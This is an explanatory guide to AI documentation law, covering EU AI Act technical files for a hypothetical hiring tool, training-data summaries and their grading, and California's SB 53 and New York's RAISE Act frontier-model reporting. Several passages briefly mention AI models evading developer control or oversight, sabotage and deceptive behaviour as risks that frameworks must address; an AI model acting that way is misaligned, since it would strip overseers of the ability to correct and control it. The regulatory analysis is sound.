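Brackenfold must register itself and Shortlist in an EU database before selling the system. The entry includes the intended purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, the countries where Brackenfold sells it, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Most of the database is public, so journalists, competitors and rejected applicants can read those selection rates. Brackenfold should write the instructions with these readers in mind, but it must include required facts even if they are embarrassing.

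Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead, and entries on policing and migration go in a section closed to the public. Public authorities that deploy listed systems must also register their use, but the supermarket chain, as a private company, does not have to.

For systems exempted under Article 6(3), the shorter entry no longer includes a summary of why the system is not high-risk. The public can now see which condition a provider relies on, but only an authority can request the provider's reasoning. The change saves the provider perhaps an hour and makes it harder for outsiders to spot a wrong classification.

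### Updating and keeping the file

Providers must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after they place the system on the market. Counting from the last sale of each version is safest. If Brackenfold sells version 3.3 until June 2029, it should keep that version's documentation until June 2039.

By then nobody will be able to rerun the tests, because the supplier will have retired the model. Brackenfold should therefore keep the scores from each test, without names, and the code that calculated the results. It should also check Annex IV before each major release, since the Commission can amend the annex as technology changes.

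The minimum period for logs is much shorter. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an industrial company's compliance guide, gives six months for deployers, and providers have the same minimum for logs under their control. If an applicant brings a discrimination claim after eight months, the record of her score may be gone even though the tool's technical documentation still exists. A careful deployer will keep logs for as long as applicants can bring claims, if data protection law allows it.

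### The simplified form and the cost

Smaller firms may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The July amendment extended this option from small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps, which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million. ACT is a trade association that had lobbied for the change. With 90 employees, Brackenfold should qualify unless its finances are unusually large or a bigger group owns it.

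A firm that takes this option must use the Commission's form rather than write its own short file. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to produce the form. Outside assessors must accept it, but this doesn't help Brackenfold, which assesses its own tool. The form also doesn't reduce the testing, because the file must still demonstrate compliance. Brackenfold should keep the evidence behind every answer, however short.

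Cost estimates are forecasts because the duties have not started. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain kinds of system. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The newer range is nearly three times the older total, and neither estimate gives a separate figure for documentation.

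A firm can estimate its own documentation costs. Suppose Brackenfold's first file takes 45 working days at €450 a day, or €20,250. If each release takes 8 days to document and the firm makes four releases a year, updates cost €14,400 a year, and their total cost passes that of the first file during the second year. Making fewer releases, or filling in version numbers and test results automatically, would therefore save more than writing a shorter first draft.

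### European standards

Annex IV lists what to document but not how much testing is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the published standard is also referenced in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits the standard for reference after checking that it reflects the Act.

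Only one standard has reached that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies, presents a standard for quality management systems, the procedures by which a provider controls design, testing and records. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard can help Brackenfold show that it has a procedure for bias tests, but not that a ratio of 0.75 is acceptable or that the log records the right events. Brackenfold can list the standard under heading 7, but should still describe there how it meets the requirements on data, logs, oversight and accuracy.

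Drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in May 2026. The catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes as long as it did over the first standard, the logging standard would gain legal effect around 1 September 2027, three months before providers of hiring tools have to comply. That would leave too little time to redesign a logging system comfortably. Brackenfold can use the draft as a checklist now, but cannot claim a presumption of conformity from it.

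The standards bodies have sped up the process by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation will then go into the next version, and that work on it begins straight after publication. The first editions may therefore contain problems already raised in the consultation, so providers should record which edition they followed.

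Others object to how the standards are developed. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Her request matters for documentation because a standard can settle in practice what counts as enough evidence, which legislators left open.

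### How documentation goes wrong

Most research on how people document AI systems is about voluntary formats. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. Documentation there was largely ad hoc. Participants often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know, and did not connect the questions with the harms the format was meant to prevent. They wanted documentation to fit their existing tools and to be automatic where possible.

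*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 22 empirical studies and found similar obstacles, including too little time, weak incentives and poor communication between teams. A legal duty to document strengthens the incentive but doesn't give anyone more time. It may also lead people to write for inspectors and overlook what the colleagues who maintain the system need.

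Based on the interviews, one easy remedy is for Brackenfold to give the draft to an employee who has never worked on Shortlist and ask her what the tool is for, which version customers use, which people it works badly for, and what happened after the last bad test. If she can't answer these questions from the file, an inspector won't be able to either.

Lack of time leads people to write files after the fact. Brackenfold has sold Shortlist since March 2025, so it will have to reconstruct some early decisions. It should date each entry to the day someone wrote it and name the source, for example "written on 7 December 2026 from the design team's emails of January 2025". If nobody remembers why the team chose a cut-off of 60 points, the team should say so in the entry and test the cut-off now. A backdated explanation is much worse than a late one, because a single email can expose it and the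 inspector may then doubt the whole file.

Files also become outdated as the product changes. Suppose the file describes version 3.3. In February the supplier replaces the underlying model without changing its name, and in March a support engineer rewrites the tool's instructions to the model for one customer. The bias entry now describes a version of the tool that nobody uses any more. Brackenfold can reduce this risk by asking the supplier for a fixed version of the model, giving every change a version number, and blocking any release that has no matching entry. Once a month, someone should compare the version numbers in a recent log record from each customer with those in the file.

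## Documenting a general-purpose model and its training data

The American developer of the underlying language model holds some of the facts Brackenfold needs for Shortlist's file. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write three documents, and Brackenfold can read two of them.

| Document | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model (Annex XI) | The AI Office, and national authorities through it, on request | Design, training process, data, computing resources, energy use |
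| Information for firms building on the model (Annex XII) | Firms such as Brackenfold | Capabilities and limits, how to integrate the model, type and origin of the data |
| Training-data summary | Everyone | The main sources of the training content |

Article 53 also requires a policy on complying with EU copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk must write safety reports as well.

### The Model Documentation Form

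Signatories of the code of practice can use one form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, for the first two documents. It covers the subjects in the table as well as the model's properties, distribution, licences and uses. Crosses beside each item show which readers it is for. For example, the supplier gives its training compute figure to the AI Office and the maximum input size to Brackenfold. Shortlist may not process the last page of a CV that exceeds this size.

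Firms building on the model should receive the documentation intended for them without having to ask. When the AI Office requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for what it strictly needs.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also lets firms request further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories must provide it within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Brackenfold's supplier replied after 18 days and declined to say whether the training data included CVs. If the supplier signed the code, its reply was four days late. The refusal may be lawful, because the code lets signatories protect trade secrets.

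A better request would have named the legal basis. The European Commission's *Annex 12* includes information on the training data, where applicable, so Brackenfold could write:

> We use your model in a hiring tool, which is a high-risk system under the AI Act. Under Annex XII, point 2(c), please tell us whether the training data included CVs or recruiters' decisions. We need this to trace the causes of bias. If part of the answer is confidential, please tell us which part.

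National authorities can also ask the AI Office to request the model's documentation if they need it to assess a high-risk system that another firm built on the model. An inspector may therefore learn something about Shortlist's model that Brackenfold could not, so Brackenfold has good reason to keep a record that it asked for the information.

Signatories must update the form when the facts change and keep earlier versions for ten years from the model's release. If the supplier released the model on 1 September 2026, it can delete every old version on 1 September 2036, including one it replaced in 2030. Brackenfold may have to keep its own file until June 2039, so it should save a copy of whatever the supplier sends.

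### The training-data summary

Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It doesn't cover documents that the model retrieves while answering, unless the provider also trains the model on them.

The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the languages in the data, the latest collection date and the amount of each kind of data. The amounts are very rough. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so two providers could tick the middle box even if one used 5,000 times as much text as the other.

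The second part lists the sources:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
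| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which products |
| Data generated by AI | Names of the models on the market that generated it; information about any others |
| Anything else | A description, for example of books the provider scanned |

The third part covers how the provider respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. Text and data mining is automated copying that EU copyright law allows unless a rightsholder objects.

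Suppose a provider trained on 8 trillion tokens from public text datasets and crawled 2 million websites itself. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the provider used, so the provider must name every public text dataset above 240 billion tokens. It must also list 200,000 domains, 10% of those it crawled. A small or medium-sized firm would list 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so it would list 1,000 after the same crawl.

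A novelist's 20-page website will probably not appear on either list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that a provider tell the owner of such a site, on request, whether it used the site's content.

The MLex article *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about which domains must be listed. "Top 10%" could mean the largest tenth of the domains, or the few domains that together supply a tenth of the content. The template's wording fits the first reading better, and a provider that uses the second should at least say so in its summary.

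The list also has a gap. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that gets all its web text from there has to name the archive but not the domains in it.

Here is a bad entry on crawling:

> We collected publicly available web content in accordance with applicable law.

A better one is:

> Our crawler, LarkBot, collected text from January 2025 to March 2026. It followed robots.txt files, in which site owners state what crawlers should not copy, and did not access pages behind passwords or paywalls. We also used the Common Crawl snapshots of May and June 2025. This file lists the 200,000 domains from which we collected the most text.

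A newspaper can use the second entry to search its server records for LarkBot, block it, and check whether its own domain is on the list.

Providers must publish the summary on their website and wherever else they distribute the model by the time it goes on the EU market. If they train the model further on data that would change the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. One summary can cover several models only if its contents would be the same for all of them. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to describe only the data it added. Brackenfold's fine-tuning was too small to make it a provider, so it doesn't have to publish a summary.

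Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some facts, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they may leave a gap but must state and justify it.

### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the first two documents, but they must still publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy. This division is sensible, because people can download an open model and test it themselves, but they can't work out from its parameters which books it was trained on.

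To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A research-only licence does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider that gives away a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations will normally need all three documents.

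Some developers misjudge these limits. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) point out that uploading a model to Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, is not enough to qualify. They also found one owner who mistook the guidelines' figure of 10^23 operations for a threshold in the Act itself. Other duties can still apply to a model below that figure, for example if someone uses it to rank job applicants.

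### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries on two scales. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce their copyright.

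The method splits the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. It gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, then weights the score by importance. It averages the scores within each section and then across sections, and converts them into grades from A+ to F. It leaves out questions that don't apply but treats optional ones as mandatory, so a provider can meet the legal minimum and still lose points.

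By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, including a Microsoft document that followed much of the template's structure, though Microsoft did not present it as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
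| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bria had an easier task than the others because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to other papers instead of describing its datasets in the summary. Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" and left out the section on user data.

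The grades are more informative than the exact percentages. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is weaker than two people scoring independently. The overall scores also don't quite match the description of how they were calculated. For example, the plain average of Bielik's section scores for usefulness is about 83%, but its reported overall usefulness score is 71%.

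#### From 5 summaries to 80

By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the number had risen to 39. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which maintains the grades, reported an average of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries found, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none.

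The total has doubled since August, but coverage has not improved. In August the Lab had found summaries for 39 of 59 entries on its lists, or 66%. It has now found 80 of 126, or 63%. These figures are rough because one summary can cover several models and the Lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary.

Small companies and publicly funded projects that favour openness scored best. Ten of the 64 graded summaries received at least B+ on both scales, all from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria, Hugging Face and Domyn. None came from a large American or Chinese developer. Every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI received D+ for usefulness, and Google's two received C. Organisations with far less money wrote better summaries, so cost is a weak justification for a vague one.

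In August, the Lab found the same kinds of gaps in many summaries:

- **Websites:** No provider listed the domains it had crawled.
- **Common Crawl:** Most providers said they used it, but not which snapshots, so nobody could check which pages were in the training data.
- **Crawler names:** Some providers, including Mistral, left these out, so website owners did not know what to block.
- **Models covered:** Google used one document for a whole family of models, despite differences in how it had trained them.
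- **Actions taken:** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which does not tell readers whether it did.

The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* suggests that the AI Office host all summaries on one portal. This would cost little and save every rightsholder from repeating the same search.

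Providers have said little in reply. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. Blankvoort and colleagues also asked the four providers with clearly labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team answered. It confirmed the problems and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply.

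### Other measures of model documentation

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much 13 large developers disclose about their models and business practices. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new indicators and companies in 2025. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

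IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet four of IBM's Granite models are on the Lab's list of missing summaries, so a good record of voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee that a company has written the document the law requires. xAI has since published a summary for Grok 4.5 that received a C on both scales, and its usefulness grade was better than any of OpenAI's. This suggests that a legal duty can make a company that volunteers very little disclose some information.

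Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated xAI very differently, placing it among the best developers with about 80%. They gave safety testing and critical risks 45% of the marks and data only 15%, so anyone who cites a transparency score should check what it measures.

For the Atlas, three language models graded the public documentation of 50 AI models by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. The method is cheap enough to repeat after every release, but its results depend on how well the search tool finds documents and how well the language models interpret them. The largest gap was in the reporting of tests for deceptive behaviour, where the documentation lost 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 models. Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documentation they reviewed, including 97 for information on how to use a model. A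 buyer comparing ten models may therefore have to read ten documents in full.

In their November 2026 study of Hugging Face, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards, the pages that describe models, datasets and applications. Only 1,394 of them, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Most of these contained a sentence or short paragraph that claimed compliance or made users responsible for it, without explaining how anyone had complied.

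Many of the models on the platform are small or have only one task, and Article 53 does not require a card to name the Act, so the low figure does not show that nearly everyone there is breaking the law. The study is better evidence that the statements people do make are of little use. A buyer could check a linked training-data summary, but the sentence "This model complies with the EU AI Act" gives them nothing to check.

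### California's AB 2013

A California law, AB 2013, has required public disclosure of information about training data since 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems and services, not only general-purpose models.

| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI offered to the public in California, including those who substantially modify it |
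| Older products | Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Covers products released since 1 January 2022 |
| Format | Fixed template | High-level summary on 12 topics, with no template |
| Sources | Large public datasets and top crawled domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Copyright | How the provider respected opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
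| Personal data | Whether the provider used its own users' data | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The Californian law is broader in one important respect, because fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification and the law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third threshold. If Brackenfold fine-tuned a model for a public careers chatbot and offered it to Californians, it could owe a summary in California even though it owes none in the EU. But the Californian summary doesn't require a list of domains, and a developer can describe its data in much vaguer terms.

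xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, a few days before the law took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had argued in general terms and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. His decision was about a temporary block and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

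### Trade secrets and the rightsholders' reply

Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers spend heavily on finding, filtering and mixing data, and a competitor who knew their sources and methods could copy the result without paying for the failed experiments. A detailed public summary might also reduce the incentive to look for better data, since rivals would learn of it within months.

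Rightsholders reply that they can't enforce a right if they don't know anyone has used their work. A photographer who suspects a model was trained on her pictures has to decide whether to pay a lawyer before she has any evidence. She also can't opt out of a crawler whose name she doesn't know.

The template is a compromise that does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of data, individual works or the names of firms that license content to them. The Commission says it left out the names because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed.

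Secrecy is easiest to justify for the data mix and filtering methods, which the template already protects. It is much harder to justify for a crawler's name, which website owners can often see in their server records. The domain list falls in between, because it could show a competitor where to look for data but doesn't reveal how heavily the developer weighted each site or what data it discarded. Developers also have a reason unrelated to competition to withhold the list, since it would give rightsholders evidence for lawsuits.

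More detail would not solve every problem for rightsholders either. If a developer copied a novel from a pirate site, even a long list of domains would not include the publisher's. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that data transparency policies often miss their aims because they draw too little on research into what makes disclosure effective.

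A duty to answer individual requests about training data would suit rightsholders and developers better than a longer public list. A novelist could ask whether a developer had trained on her website, and competitors would learn almost nothing. The Commission already recommends that developers answer such requests about domains, and making this compulsory would help people whose sites are too small to appear in any summary. Developers would need to limit bulk requests, or a rival could reconstruct the whole list by asking about one domain at a time.

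## Publishing safety frameworks and reports on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish information about the harm their models could do if misused, which training-data summaries do not cover.

Suppose Wrenfield, the American company that supplies Brackenfold's language model, trains a new model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations. This makes it a frontier developer. Its revenue last year was $800 million, which is above the $500 million threshold, so it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory in a big group can also be "large".

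### What SB 53 requires

| Document | Who must write it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report: basic facts | Every frontier developer | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Everyone |
| Transparency report: risk assessments | Large frontier developers | By the same release | Everyone |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year | Everyone |
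| Changed framework, with a justification | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days of a material change | Everyone |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |

All of these except the basic facts concern catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the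 control of its developer or user.

Ten separate cyberattacks that cost $200 million each would not meet this definition, although together they cost $2 billion. Unfair hiring would not meet it on any scale either, so Brackenfold will not learn from these documents whether Wrenfield's model is biased. Brackenfold should still read the section on restrictions, in case Wrenfield excludes hiring decisions.

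### Checking a framework

The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. SB 53 does not prescribe the answers, so the right-hand column is advice.

| Subject | What a checkable answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practices | The name and version of each standard, and any departures from it |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The capability, the test for it and the result that counts as crossing the line |
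| 3. Mitigations | Which safeguards follow from which test result |
| 4. Decisions to release a model or use it extensively in-house | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| 5. Third-party assessment | What outsiders test, and at what stage |
| 6. Updates | What triggers a new framework, and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights (the model's parameters) | Protections against theft by outsiders and by staff |
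| 8. Critical safety incidents | How staff recognise an incident and whom they tell |
| 9. Internal governance | Who checks that people follow the framework |
| 10. Risks from internal use | How the developer would notice a model evading oversight |

Anthropic, for example, wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. According to the company, the framework covers cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon in the statute, sabotage by AI and loss of control, so its scope matches the legal definition well. On subjects 2 and 3, it sets out a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and describes how Anthropic mitigates each risk. Sabotage and loss of control are also the main concerns under subject 10.

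On subject 6, the framework goes further than the law. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that it commits Anthropic to a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of a material update. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers cannot check its account of the changes against the old text. SB 53 does not require developers to keep old versions online, though such a requirement would be a sensible addition.

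Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy, an older voluntary safety policy, to a compliance document. This matters because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own frontier AI framework. A promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce.

The quickest way to check subjects 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 is to look for a name, a date or a job title. An answer without any of these is usually too vague for anyone to show that the developer failed to follow it.

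### Checking a transparency report

A developer can publish the required information as part of a system card. This saves work, but a card written mainly by researchers can easily omit the dull items. Suppose Wrenfield's draft card looks like this:

| SB 53 item | Wrenfield's draft | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Given on the first page | None |
| A way for people to contact the developer | Missing | Add a monitored email address or form |
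| Release date | "Early 2027" | Give the date |
| Languages | "Multilingual" | List the supported languages |
| Types of output | Text and images | None |
| Intended uses | Coding, writing and research | None |
| General restrictions on use | A link to the terms of use | State the main restrictions in the card |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | Tests on hacking and biology | Add loss of control, which Wrenfield's framework also covers |
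| Results | "The model is safe to release" | Give the test results |
| Involvement of third parties | "Experts tested the model" | State who tested what, and for how long |
| Other steps under the framework | Missing | State which safeguards apply and who approved the release |

Every frontier developer must provide the first seven items, and large ones must add summaries of the last four. "The model is safe to release" is a conclusion, and readers need the result behind it. A better entry is:

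> Our framework requires stronger safeguards if a model solves half of our 40 hacking tasks. This model solved 14, or 35%. The 95% interval is about 20% to 50%, so the model may be close to the threshold. An outside team repeated the test over ten days with the safeguards switched off.

With 160 tasks and the same percentage, the interval would be about 28% to 42%, which would be much stronger evidence that the model was below the threshold. SB 53 sets no minimum number of tasks.

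### Models that the developer uses only in-house

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Internal use therefore does not trigger a transparency report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release.

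The confidential summaries partly fill this gap, but they can arrive late. If Wrenfield sends one on 1 January 2027, starts using a new model internally on 5 January and releases it on 20 March, the next summary is due on 1 April. The state could therefore receive its first summary on the model after the model's public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would solve the problem.

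Developers also largely decide what the summaries contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under "usage", Wrenfield could state that the model writes and runs code on the company's own servers, which affects the risk more than the number of employees with an account.

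Only officials who need the information may see the summaries. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot use a records request to compare them with the company's public statements.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A black box marked "confidential" is a bad redaction. A better one is:

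> We removed two paragraphs on how our filter detects requests about pathogens, because they would help people evade it.

SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full text to the state. If Wrenfield redacts a page in March 2027, it must keep the original until March 2032, but officials might never ask to see it.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule can apply to statements outside the required documents, such as those in an interview or a blog post. If Wrenfield's chief executive says that outsiders test every model before release, but the company released its latest model without outside testing, the statement could be a violation. True statements can also mislead, for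 example if the model card reports three hacking tests that the model passed but omits a fourth that it failed.

Statements are exempt if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This should protect a researcher who relies on a careful test that later proves faulty, but it may not protect an executive who sincerely believes something he never checked.

SB 53's penalty clause allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but face no fine under that clause for violations.

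### New York and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version uses the same $500 million test as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

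A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and fees from large developers will help fund the office. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A developer that reuses its Californian framework in New York should therefore check for new rules before each update.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can follow the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models. The chapter names four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation is not a separate category in SB 53. Signatories send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, necessary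 to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Report on each model | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries | Confidential periodic reports | AI Office |

The AI Office therefore sees more than the public does in California, where readers get only a redacted report. But the public reports' readers include rival researchers and former employees, who may notice a false claim that an official would miss. Wrenfield could write the full EU report first, then cut it down for the American version and record the reason for each cut. If it starts with the public version, it will have to go back to its engineers for the missing detail.

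### What developers change in their frameworks

SB 53 requires developers to justify each material change to a framework, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. To test how much readers can learn from developers' accounts of their changes, Zhu collected the public frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

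| What the developer's account did | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Named only the commitment or the general kind of commitment | 134 | 34% |
| Did not identify the change | 118 | 30% |
| Total | 392 | 100% |

These figures come from the eight pairs for which the developer published an account. Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers were also less open about weakened commitments, 70% of which they did not fully identify, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

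An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0, it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes in its account of the revision.

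Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu resolved disagreements. No second person coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed mostly about whether an account identified a change fully or partly, so the 30% is more reliable than the split between the other two rows.

The study measures how informative the accounts are, not whether developers obey the law, and a vague justification may satisfy SB 53. The clearest legal question concerns xAI, which made 44 material changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 versions and published no account of them. If xAI meets the law's revenue threshold and the revision as a whole was a "material modification", a term the law does not define, it had to publish a justification within 30 days.

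Here is a bad justification:

> We have updated our framework to make our safeguards clearer and more flexible.

A better one is:

> In section 4, we no longer require outside testing of models that solve fewer than 10 of our 40 hacking tasks. This weakens the commitment. In six such tests, outsiders found nothing that our own staff had missed. The attached marked-up copy shows every other change.

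The marked-up copy is the most useful part. In one revision Zhu traced, Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written accounts fully identified only three. Anyone who relies on a framework should also save a dated copy, because developers replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of those replacements were material.

### Whether developers should set their own standards

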